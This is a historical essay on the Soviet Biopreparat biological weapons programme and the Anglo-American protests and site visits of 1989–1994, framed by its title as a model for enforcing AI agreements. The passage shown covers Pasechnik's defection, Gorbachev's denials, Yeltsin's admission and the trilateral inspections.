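# The British and American protests to Gorbachev over Biopreparat, and their use as a model for enforcing AI agreements

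## The treaty, the hidden programme and the defector

Biopreparat was a nominally civilian Soviet organisation. From the 1970s it did much of the research for the largest biological weapons programme in history. The work broke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty that the Soviet Union had helped to write. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in private, first through their ambassadors and then through their leaders, and the dispute continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

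A démarche is a formal protest or request that one government delivers to another through its diplomats. It is one form of compliance diplomacy, in which one party to a treaty presses another, privately or publicly, to admit and end a suspected breach. The Biopreparat case is a long example of compliance diplomacy. It is relevant to any future agreement to limit artificial intelligence because forbidden AI work, like forbidden biological work, could look much like permitted work.

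### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons. Britain, which had already dropped its own programme, was proposing a treaty to ban such weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final wording with the Americans. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that this wording dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site checks of laboratories.

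Governments signed the *Biological Weapons Convention* in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union became its depositary states, which keep its official records. The treaty forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The ban depends on the purpose of the work rather than the germ involved, so members may work with dangerous organisms for protective, preventive or other peaceful ends.

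The rule therefore depended on intention, and nobody had a right to inspect. Intention is harder to judge in biology than in most fields because so much of the work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable" in a public report on the Soviet threat. A study of how a germ spreads through the air may help a hospital or a bomb designer. Satellites can photograph the building but can't show what the study is for.

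### The programme and its cover

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from 1928. The papers behind the decision are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs it from interviews and memoirs. He gives the leading role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling body. Soviet biology had lost a generation to Trofim Lysenko, who opposed genetics with the backing of Stalin and Khrushchev, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. The army had that money, and several scientists who spoke to Zilinskas and Leitenberg thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons.

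Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former American weapons site in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this doubt by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, even after Nixon's announcement, that a secret American programme continued. Officials ended the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg believes that it made no difference to the Soviet decision. The party documents he obtained never mention it, but they begin only in 1986, so his view rests mainly on what former officials and scientists told him.

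The enlarged programme had four main parts. The Ministry of Defence ran closed institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk under the 15th Directorate, a small office of the General Staff. The ministries of agriculture and health had their own facilities, and Biopreparat was the new fourth part. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were mobilisation plants, which did not need to make any weapons until ordered to and could then begin large-scale production within a year.

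Biopreparat's leading institutes were at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, at Koltsovo in Siberia (the centre later known as Vector) and in Leningrad, and it had a large plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. A general ran it and it reported to the 15th Directorate, though officially it was part of the Soviet biotechnology industry, which made medicines and food supplements. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, gives 25,000 employees in the 1980s, while Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer who helped to debrief Pasechnik, puts the figure at 50,000 or more. Some of the gap may arise because Davis is describing a system that built its own laboratory equipment as well as doing research.

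In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis explained that work under a civilian label, outside recognisable military sites, is much harder to spot. He added that if inspectors do turn up, the managers can say the work is commercial and refuse to show it on grounds of commercial secrecy.

Staff were also told cover stories, or "legends", which Leitenberg's lecture slides at CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre, describe in layers. The open legend, for neighbours and junior employees, was that the institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. People more closely involved were told the closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance were officially told that the aim was offensive. At Vector, 30 out of 4,200 people had that clearance.

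It is less clear how many of the rest were fooled. Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that one would have to be barely weaned not to understand. But scientists who understood the work did not necessarily know that it was illegal. Those at the military institutes were told about the BWC and assured that the Americans were cheating. Their colleagues at Biopreparat say that nobody told them of the treaty, and when *Pravda* announced in 1975 that it had come into force, the newspaper left out the articles that state the ban. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave occasional briefings on the American threat but offered no evidence for it. A scientist with a bad conscience therefore had little to judge the work against, and few colleagues who could have confirmed the whole picture.

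### Sverdlovsk and the first protests

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. The first report reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then reviewed satellite images and signals intercepts from the spring, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified records. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and found that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

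By March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies had concluded, in a paper that the State Department has since published as *Intelligence Assessment*, that the number of victims pointed to more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would require. The committee saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that weapons stocks had played a role in the accident but seeing too little evidence of current production.

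The United States delivered a démarche on 17 March, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva for their first review of it. Three days later, in a reply preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), Moscow blamed the outbreak on meat from infected cattle, sold in breach of veterinary rules, and accused Washington of using an invented pretext to cast a shadow on the treaty. Viktor Komplektov, the official who read out the reply, also complained that everything said during the ambassador's call at the ministry had been in the press within a day. A State Department spokesman had in fact spoken publicly of "disturbing indications" of a breach. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* treated the affair as another case of the Carter administration overreacting and sending mixed signals.

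Later exchanges followed the same pattern. The CISSM slides count six or seven American démarches under Carter and Reagan, to which the Soviets usually answered that the complaint itself was harming the BWC or détente. In October 1980, *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* reported a Soviet remark that the two sides had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and that more talk would be useless.

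Disagreement among American scientists about the facts did not help. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons, to look at the evidence, and he was sceptical. Much of it was second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data in the United States, and judged the tainted-meat account "completely plausible". The Reagan administration had also weakened its case by pairing Sverdlovsk with a charge that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Meselson was among the people who investigated that charge, which did not hold up.

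Meselson was wrong about the meat. After the Soviet collapse he took a team to Sverdlovsk, where autopsy material showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Mapping showed that almost all of them had been in a narrow plume downwind of Compound 19 on the day of the release. The team published its findings in 1994, but experts still disagreed about the size of the release. Meselson estimated it at a gram or less, which defensive research could have explained, while American weapons experts insisted it was pounds. The BWC allows defensive research, so proof of a leak from a military laboratory did not quite prove a violation. Throughout the 1980s the Americans had lacked even proof of a leak.

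State Department messages from the end of the decade show how little progress American diplomats had made. In July 1988 the State Department (1988) told the Moscow embassy to press for answers through official channels, since Soviet representatives had been dealing mostly with private American groups. The embassy reported that a Soviet official looked at the unsigned paper he had just received and asked whether it was an official request. In May 1989 the State Department sent its *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), asking for "further clarification" about the Sverdlovsk facility and proposing that the two countries swap lists of scientific papers they had already published. The declassified text does not mention Biopreparat.

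### Pasechnik

Five months later Pasechnik came to Britain on a business trip and defected. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but Leitenberg and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, both give late October, which fits better with the mild American message in May. Pasechnik told Urban that he defected because the work disgusted him and he wanted to help stop the programme.

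He had taken on the Leningrad institute in 1975 and spent about five years fighting for staff, equipment and premises before its work began in earnest. Nobody told him outright what the institute was for, but he said he worked it out from the top-secret documents that crossed his desk. It studied how to make disease agents more effective as weapons, using harmless vaccine strains in place of the real agents because it was in the middle of a city. As a director, he also knew what Biopreparat's governing council had ordered and what the sites at Obolensk, Koltsovo and the Aral Sea contributed. He said he learned only after defecting that all this broke a treaty. As a defector he had an interest in saying so, though his account agrees with what other Biopreparat scientists have reported.

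Pasechnik had seen only the civilian half of the programme, which was separate from the Defence Ministry's institutes. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, such as how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

Davis remembers his heart sinking at the first message about what Pasechnik was saying, because it implied weapons meant to decide a whole war. By the late 1980s he and his colleagues were already convinced that a large secret programme existed. They had "quite a lot of the bones" of it, but not the detail about weapons. They spent months taking Pasechnik through his account, with specialists from other departments, and brought the Americans in very early. Davis says little about how they cross-checked particular claims, but they could plainly compare the account with what they already knew, and it fitted. Outside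 confirmation came later, from visits to the sites in 1991 and from a second, more senior defector, Ken Alibek, in 1992.

A single human source is ordinarily weak evidence, and the yellow rain affair had just shown how damaging a confident accusation based on poor evidence could be. Pasechnik's account carried more weight than a decade of satellite images and émigré reports, mainly because he could explain the purpose of the work. The treaty's prohibition depended on purpose, which photographs could not establish. His account didn't depend on Sverdlovsk either, so the dispute over tainted meat no longer mattered much. He could also name institutes, most of them supposedly civilian, which let diplomats ask more specific questions than whether Moscow was complying with the treaty. Davis, describing the earlier difficulty from the official's side, says that before ministers will accuse another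 state of something this large, "you have to be very sure of your ground".

Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also now speaking of openness in arms control, and the Americans had already quoted that language back to it in their message of May 1989. Even so, when President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in early December, some five weeks after the defection, he did not raise the subject. Davis's papers reached the top of the British government, Bush and Margaret Thatcher approved a joint démarche the following spring, and their ambassadors delivered it in Moscow on 14 May 1990.

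## The protests of 1990 and 1991 and the Kremlin's answers

Much of the evidence for how Moscow handled the protests comes from the files of Vitaly Katayev. He was a defence industry engineer who joined the staff of the party's Central Committee and became a key deputy to Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry. Katayev's reports, letters and diaries now fill 20 boxes at Stanford, according to the Hoover Institution's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. Hoffman obtained thousands of pages that Katayev had collected, and eight documents on biological weapons appeared in English in 2010. Readers can use them to compare what British and American officials told Moscow with what Soviet officials were telling each other.

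### The January quarrel

Soviet officials began preparing for awkward questions within weeks of Pasechnik's defection. On 19 December 1989 one of them drafted a memorandum on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, which people at home and abroad kept asking about. According to the draft, senior officials had discussed the matter and decided to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes. The official who wrote it also hinted that the military compound might have been involved, so at least one person close to the decision had reason to doubt that explanation.

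The Foreign Ministry wanted to make a small concession. On 5 January 1990 it sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution under which Moscow would have told the West that it was investigating the accident. The ministry also suggested exchanging some information with the Americans about this and other biological weapons questions.

Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound. He also opposed exchanging information with the Americans, because doing so would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, since an honest exchange could contradict those statements only if they were false.

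Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, backed down the next day. He blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov, who had mentioned the subject to 15 Soviet officials, should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The quarrel lasted less than a week. It left the Foreign Ministry, which would have to answer any foreign protest, with no authority to say anything new.

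### The démarche and the Zaikov letter

On 14 May the British and American ambassadors, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered the joint démarche to several officials, including Alexander Bessmertnykh, first deputy to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. According to Bessmertnykh's detailed notes, which ended up in Katayev's files, the ambassadors said they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg's CISSM slides date the démarche to 15 May and name a different recipient, Berdennikov, while his 2014 paper dates it to mid-March. The March date is probably a mistake, since his own count of Western approaches starts in May.

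The two governments wanted to keep the matter private. Leitenberg paraphrases their message as "We don't want any public discussion. Let's settle quietly." They had good reason to be careful with Gorbachev that month. The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) quotes a cable about Gorbachev's crisis of power that Matlock sent to Washington three days before the démarche, in which he described "less a man in control than an embattled leader". A private protest also gave Gorbachev a chance to shut the programme down without public disgrace. The British government still kept the details confidential after the Soviet Union collapsed. In Hansard's *HC Deb 27 January 1993 vol 217 c701W* (1993), part of the official record of the British Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg confirmed a two-year series of confidential exchanges on the subject but refused to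 publish them.

Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and on 15 May Zaikov sent him and Shevardnadze a three-page typed letter. Zaikov did not deny that the programme existed. He wrote that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had 12 "recipes", meaning weapons formulations, and the means to use them. But his account of the programme's history and activities was selective, and Leitenberg finds some outright disinformation in the letter. Zaikov also claimed that the Americans were doing the same thing, though according to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found a place in the United States where such work could have been going on. Hoffman takes the letter as proof that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their own president as well as to foreigners.

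Gorbachev had put his question to Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, and he had few other people to ask. Leitenberg's slides list only four men who "know everything": Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Leitenberg presumes that the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development, also knew. Shevardnadze, who had to do most of the talking to the Americans, was not one of the four and had trouble getting information.

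On the day of the letter, Zaikov, Yazov, Kryuchkov and Shevardnadze also signed a note proposing instructions for talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state, who was about to arrive in Moscow. The Politburo approved the instructions on 16 May, as recorded in the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990). The main task was a treaty to halve the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The instructions spend pages on missiles, tanks, aircraft and the future of Germany, and include one short passage on biological weapons near the end. Shevardnadze was to praise the consultations the two countries had already begun and suggest that their delegations draft an agreement on openness in the autumn. The passage mentions "existing concerns" about the treaty banning biological weapons, but not the accusation that two ambassadors had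 brought to the Foreign Ministry the day before the note was signed. Perhaps the signatories were keeping it from other members of the Politburo.

### Baker, Bush and Thatcher

Baker raised the matter himself on 17 May, when Shevardnadze took him sightseeing at the monastery in Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the Defence Ministry's closed biological institutes. In the limousine on the way, with only their interpreters present, Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. Zaikov had addressed his letter to both Gorbachev and Shevardnadze two days earlier, so Shevardnadze either had not read it or was pretending not to know.

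The next day Gorbachev received Baker warmly. In the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Gorbachev and Baker* (1990), he opened by comparing US-Soviet relations to capital, which "likes it when it grows".

Bush spoke to Gorbachev about biological weapons in private at Camp David on 2 June 1990, during a summit where the most contentious issue was whether a united Germany would belong to NATO. Leitenberg thinks Bush handled the subject badly. By his account, Bush kept saying "I'm not sure" and found it too much to read and deliver the CIA's ten-page summary of Pasechnik's evidence himself. Leitenberg warns that the story depends on Soviet documents and Gorbachev's own book. Gorbachev had good reason to remember the accusation as vague. Even so, the story would fit the way American officials handled the dispute, since they handed over one version after another of the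 same CIA summary.

Thatcher arrived in Moscow the following week. The Foreign Office had written her a separate brief on biological weapons, with background and "lines to take", according to the file list in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)*. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, also included the subject in his own briefing, along with about fifteen other topics. It came up when she met Gorbachev on 8 June, according to the archive's catalogue entry for the official record, *Soviet Union*, which lists it between Lithuania and the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky.

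Thatcher and Gorbachev talked for two and a half hours, with Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev the only other Soviet official present, and then continued over lunch with Shevardnadze and Braithwaite. In a letter that day, *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*, Powell (1990) reported that Thatcher had found Gorbachev "a bit less ebullient than usual" but apparently in control of events, and good-humoured throughout. Either she accused him gently or he took the accusation very well. The latter is more likely, since Leitenberg describes the British as "very tough" in the dispute.

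In public Thatcher gave Gorbachev her full support. Her speech that day backed his reforms and German unity, according to the summary in the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Prime Minister Thatcher addresses Mikhail Gorbachev*. Braithwaite's later account of the visit in *Gorbachev and Thatcher*, drawn from his diary, describes the lunch, at which she told Gorbachev that he needed better central government machinery and offered him Britain's experience in advising Indians and Africans. The account doesn't mention biological weapons, though Braithwaite had delivered the démarche himself less than four weeks before the visit.

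### Shevardnadze's reply

Officials of Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission wrote the response to the démarche. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought it to the Foreign Ministry. Karpov, who had tried in January to be slightly more open, said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true".

In July Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, in Paris. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to decide how Shevardnadze should reply when he saw Baker in Siberia. Two versions of the reply survive, a draft in the Meselson Archive's *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990) and the final talking points in the same archive's *Biological weapons*. In both, Shevardnadze was to say that nobody in the Soviet Union was at present doing anything in breach of the treaty, and that "we have no biological weapons".

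The words "at present" limited the denial to current activity, but it was still false. The Politburo papers that Leitenberg used show that advanced weapons research had not stopped, and that officials expected production to continue until mid-1991. In the final version, the drafters added a sentence about "special decisions" by the political leadership, followed by instructions to the authorities to ensure strict compliance. This was an odd addition, because a country that had been obeying the treaty for 15 years would hardly have needed such instructions.

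The second half of the reply was more useful to the West. Without waiting for an agreement on openness, the Soviet government offered to arrange visits to any biological facility that the Americans had named in their memo. American scientists could also work at these sites, starting that year, to see for themselves that the research was legal. The final version added an offer of joint research on defence against biological weapons. Moscow was also considering a law to make breaches of the treaty a crime. The drafters limited the visits to sites on the American list to avoid revealing any new ones, but they still offered access to buildings that no foreign inspector had a right to enter.

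Shevardnadze and Baker met at Irkutsk on 1 August, their eleventh meeting of the year. Before they had finished, Baker's press assistant brought him a note saying that Iraq had probably invaded Kuwait. Shevardnadze didn't believe it, his assistant recalled in *Timur Stepanov (re Shevardnadze), 1990*, an interview with Kalinina (1990). The invasion gave the Americans another reason to want Soviet cooperation.

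In his memoirs, Shevardnadze came close to confessing. He wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

British and American experts made the first visits in January 1991, after months of further negotiation. The protests continued, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Bush, Thatcher, their foreign ministers, the ambassadors or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. John Major, who replaced Thatcher in November 1990, also challenged Gorbachev, according to Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Leitenberg summarises Gorbachev's answers as going from "I don't know, but I will find out" to "We don't have any", to which Gorbachev added that he had heard the Americans did.

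### What Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman is more cautious. He finds Gorbachev's role in the programme unclear before 15 May 1990. Zaikov's letter shows that Gorbachev received some details on that date.

The main evidence that Gorbachev knew earlier is a Politburo discussion in November 1986, a year and a half after he became party leader. Soviet diplomats were negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons, and the leadership expected it to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites one day. Under the heading "Special Problems", the Politburo began planning to destroy all biological weapons stockpiles and the production lines for filling weapons within 18 months, but research was to continue. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat won repeated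 extensions, into 1990, and Leitenberg thinks the destruction did not begin until late 1989.

The leader of the Politburo could hardly have missed a plan of this kind, though he might have missed a good deal else. Leitenberg himself says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and that the KGB controlled the information he received. If they told him that the stockpiles were being eliminated and that what remained was defensive, he could have thought the Western accusations exaggerated or out of date. His government was declaring to the other members of the treaty that it had only a defensive programme.

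None of this excuses Gorbachev's denials after mid-May 1990. Zaikov misled him about what the programme had done, but not about whether it existed, and Gorbachev kept telling Western leaders that there was no programme. He most likely lied about its existence while knowing less than he should have about its size.

Gorbachev probably avoided an admission to protect relations with the West, not because he wanted to use the weapons. Chernyaev wrote in his diary entry for 2 January 1990 that Gorbachev knew nobody was going to attack the Soviet Union (*The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1990*, 2010). To Chernyaev, the most important thing about the Malta summit was that the two countries had stopped being enemies. An admission would have put that at risk by showing that the Soviet Union had been breaking a disarmament treaty throughout the years when Gorbachev was asking the West to sign new ones.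 Shevardnadze's talking points for Baker acknowledged that the state's "credibility and prestige" were at issue.

### Why the programme survived the protests

By 1990 Gorbachev was losing control of the country. The Warsaw Pact was breaking up, the Baltic republics and Georgia wanted independence, Moscow and other cities were short of food, and Boris Yeltsin was becoming a rival. According to the National Security Archive, the American embassy thought Gorbachev's visit to Washington had come across at home like a campaign against Yeltsin. In the second half of the year he turned for support to the army and the KGB, the institutions he would have had to confront over biological weapons. Leitenberg regards this weakness as the best available explanation.

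Resistance from the generals can't be the whole explanation, since Gorbachev did make them accept larger losses. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, was one of a series of agreements under which, by Leitenberg's figures, some 40,000 tanks were destroyed. The difference may be that he could bargain openly over tanks and get Western cuts in exchange. The West had no biological weapons to give up, and Gorbachev could not convince foreigners that he had abolished his own without first admitting that he had them. He would also have had to rely mostly on the people running the program to tell him whether they had obeyed an order to stop.

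Nothing in the record of these exchanges suggests that Bush or Thatcher made any of their other dealings with Gorbachev conditional on an honest answer about Biopreparat. Leitenberg says the Western governments did not want to weaken him. They also had a great deal of other business with him: the reunification of Germany and its place in NATO, the nuclear arms treaty and, from August 1990, Iraq. Gorbachev could deny everything, see the rest of the relationship continue, and reasonably conclude that denial was enough. A harder line might have forced a confession, or it might have helped the hardliners who tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

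The threat of inspections under a different treaty had led the Politburo to discuss destroying the stockpiles three years before Pasechnik defected, so the protests did not prompt that decision. His defection may have sped up the work, since the destruction seems to have begun at about the same time, but Leitenberg offers no evidence of a link. The evidence that the protests led to the site visits is much stronger. In mid-May 1990 the Politburo would authorise only talks about an agreement on openness. Eleven weeks later, after several protests, Shevardnadze offered to let Americans into any facility on their list.

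## The site visits and the trilateral process, 1991 to 1996

In August 1990 the Soviet government offered to open its biological sites and asked for nothing in return. By the end of the year, when officials met to work out the details, it expected to send its own team to Western sites. David Kelly, then head of microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, described what followed in a chapter of *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC. He went on the visits in all three countries. Because the official reports were still classified when he wrote, much of the story depends on his account.

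### Four institutes in January 1991

Before anyone could travel, the two sides had to agree on how many institutes the visitors would see and which ones, how long they could stay, what they could record, which vaccinations they needed, and where each site began and ended. Kelly regretted the delay, because it gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited Obolensk, Koltsovo, the Institute of Immunology at Chekhov near Moscow, and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. The two governments chose these sites because Pasechnik knew them well and the governments had recent, detailed information about them. The team had at most 15 members, including interpreters and logistics staff, and it had little experience of arms control inspections.

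At Obolensk the hosts closed the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules. Kelly called these grounds spurious. Officials also argued with the visitors over a chamber for explosive tests, where he believed a closer look would have revealed weapons work. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them, but could not properly explain why the virus was there. In Leningrad the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that a set of mills was for grinding salt.

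These were poor explanations, but the visitors had few ways to disprove them. They could not work with documents, had to argue about taking samples, and did not have time to investigate anything in detail. They confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the institutes but did not find what Kelly called the proverbial "smoking gun".

Ken Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the visits, provided better evidence of the deception. After he reached the United States in 1992, he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors both before they arrived and while they were there. Kelly thought that information from defectors had been crucial throughout. The hosts did not describe their work honestly, so the visitors had to check what they saw against defectors' accounts and satellite images. Without that information, they might have believed the story about the salt.

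### The Soviet visit to America

A Soviet team that included Alibek toured four American sites in December 1991, with a few British observers. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, puts the visit to one of them, Fort Detrick in Maryland, in mid-1992. But he also says it took place just as the Soviet Union dissolved, which fits Kelly's date of December 1991.

Fort Detrick, Dugway in Utah and Pine Bluff in Arkansas had contributed to the offensive programme that Nixon ended in 1969. The fourth site, in Pennsylvania, supplied vaccines to the armed forces. The Soviet visitors saw derelict weapons-filling lines, dilapidated bunkers and partly dismantled test chambers. They also saw working test grids at Dugway, which the Americans had used for defensive purposes around the time of the Gulf War. The Soviet side then claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.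 Kelly dismissed this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. He was probably right, though it can be hard to tell an abandoned plant from one held in reserve, and the Soviet Union had built several reserve plants.

### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month, and Russia took over its treaty obligations. In January 1992, shortly before visiting Bush, President Boris Yeltsin referred in a speech to "a lag in implementing" the BWC. Leitenberg treats this mild phrase as the admission Britain and the United States had been seeking since Pasechnik's defection. In February Yeltsin and his military adviser promised to halt the research and cut its budget to zero. On 11 April Yeltsin issued a decree banning biological programmes that broke the treaty, and confirmed that the Soviet Union had run one.

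Unlike Gorbachev, Yeltsin could blame the breach on the Soviet leaders he had replaced. Money may also have mattered, because American legislation barred aid for destroying Russia's strategic weapons unless the US president could certify that Moscow was committed to moving towards compliance with its arms control agreements. Leitenberg lists this condition alongside the diplomatic pressure as a reason Russia curtailed the programme.

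Yeltsin assigned a committee under General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces, to carry out the decree. Russia also sent the United Nations a declaration of the past work, including that at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. According to Urban, Russian officials said flatly that everything had stopped on the day of the decree.

Western governments soon learned from another defector that the programme had not ended. In August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, who was running the State Department, protested to the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev. Kelly dates the protest to 22 August, while Urban, who obtained a copy of the letter, gives 24 August. Hurd and Eagleburger wrote that parts of the programme were "being continued covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge", which allowed Yeltsin to act without admitting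 that he had lied. They also warned that the issue could undermine confidence in Russia's relations with both countries, a threat that does not appear in the record of the 1990 protests.

Some Russian officials probably did not know what was happening. Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, told Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

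### The Trilateral Statement

Berdennikov led the Russian side when officials of the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992. The U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) contains the full text of the Trilateral Statement they agreed. Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its testing facility. It said it had also cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50 per cent and their research funding by 30 per cent. Leitenberg points out that these cuts fell well short of the zero budget promised in February, though the figures may include permitted defensive work.

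Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. After the first visits, Russian teams would make comparable visits to American and British sites.

Russia did not commit to opening its military laboratories. Urban's description of the outcome as an agreement allowing inspections of suspected biological warfare establishments makes it sound as if Russia had promised to open them all, but the three governments only listed visits to military sites as a subject for working groups, and specified that the visits would be "on a reciprocal basis". Russia therefore broke no firm promise in the statement when it later kept visitors out of these sites. This was a serious gap, because Kelly believed that Biopreparat was only "at the periphery of the programme".

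Another subject on the list was whether any site in the three countries had "specific equipment or excess capacity inconsistent with their stated purpose". This gave inspectors a way around the BWC's dependence on intention. They would ask what a site was for, work out what equipment that purpose required and on what scale, and compare this with what they found. If a plant's managers said it made animal vaccines, they would have to explain why it had room for a weapons-filling line. The test suited the idle Soviet mobilisation plants especially well, because their unused capacity might be the only visible evidence.

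The test would have been less useful against a small research laboratory, which can do forbidden work without spare capacity. The three governments were also supposed to reach their findings jointly, so Russia could have blocked any finding it disliked. They never set up a group to apply the test. Kelly writes that they planned six working groups, but the minister Tony Lloyd told Parliament that there was only one, which had met twice (Hansard, 1999).

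### The visits to Russia

Yeltsin had already ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's old institute. A commission of senior Russian academics carried it out from 18 to 21 November 1992, with British and American observers. According to Kelly, the observers ended up asking the questions while the investigators watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers were deeply frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the work still going on there.

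Urban visited the institute with a film crew the following month. Its director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that it had "never had any direct contact with making biological weapons", although Moscow had already told the United Nations that the institute had. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

In May 1993 the three countries agreed on more detailed rules to protect commercial secrets. Hosts had to brief the visitors and provide staff who could talk about past work, but the rules limited sampling and recording. This was managed access, in which visitors accept limits on what they may see, sample or record so that the host can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Only eight months earlier, Russia had agreed to "unrestricted access". Managed access can work if a host who restricts access finds another way to answer the visitors' question. Kelly found that it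 failed in Russia because it needed a high level of cooperation, and that abusing it could make visitors more suspicious.

British and American teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, then Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. The minister Douglas Hogg counted five sites in Hansard (1994) because he included the November 1992 inquiry, and he dated the first two visits to September. Kelly dated them to October, as did Lloyd in a later answer. Russia was supposed to get 24 hours' notice of each visit, but the visitors sometimes gave notice on a Friday for a Monday visit, and Kelly thought the sites had clearly been prepared.

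The visitors could choose only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see. The Russians drew the boundaries by legal ownership, and offered access to the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site. At Pokrov they denied that the site had any connection with an associated research institute. The government had hidden its weapons programme behind civilian organisations, and could now use the legal divisions between them to keep inspectors out.

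Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams saw large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, test chambers, stricter containment than the work then under way needed, and space for weapons-filling lines. They were in effect applying the excess-capacity test themselves. Their findings were good evidence of the sites' purpose since 1975, but weaker evidence of what Russia then intended to do with them. Kelly reports considerable disagreement about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

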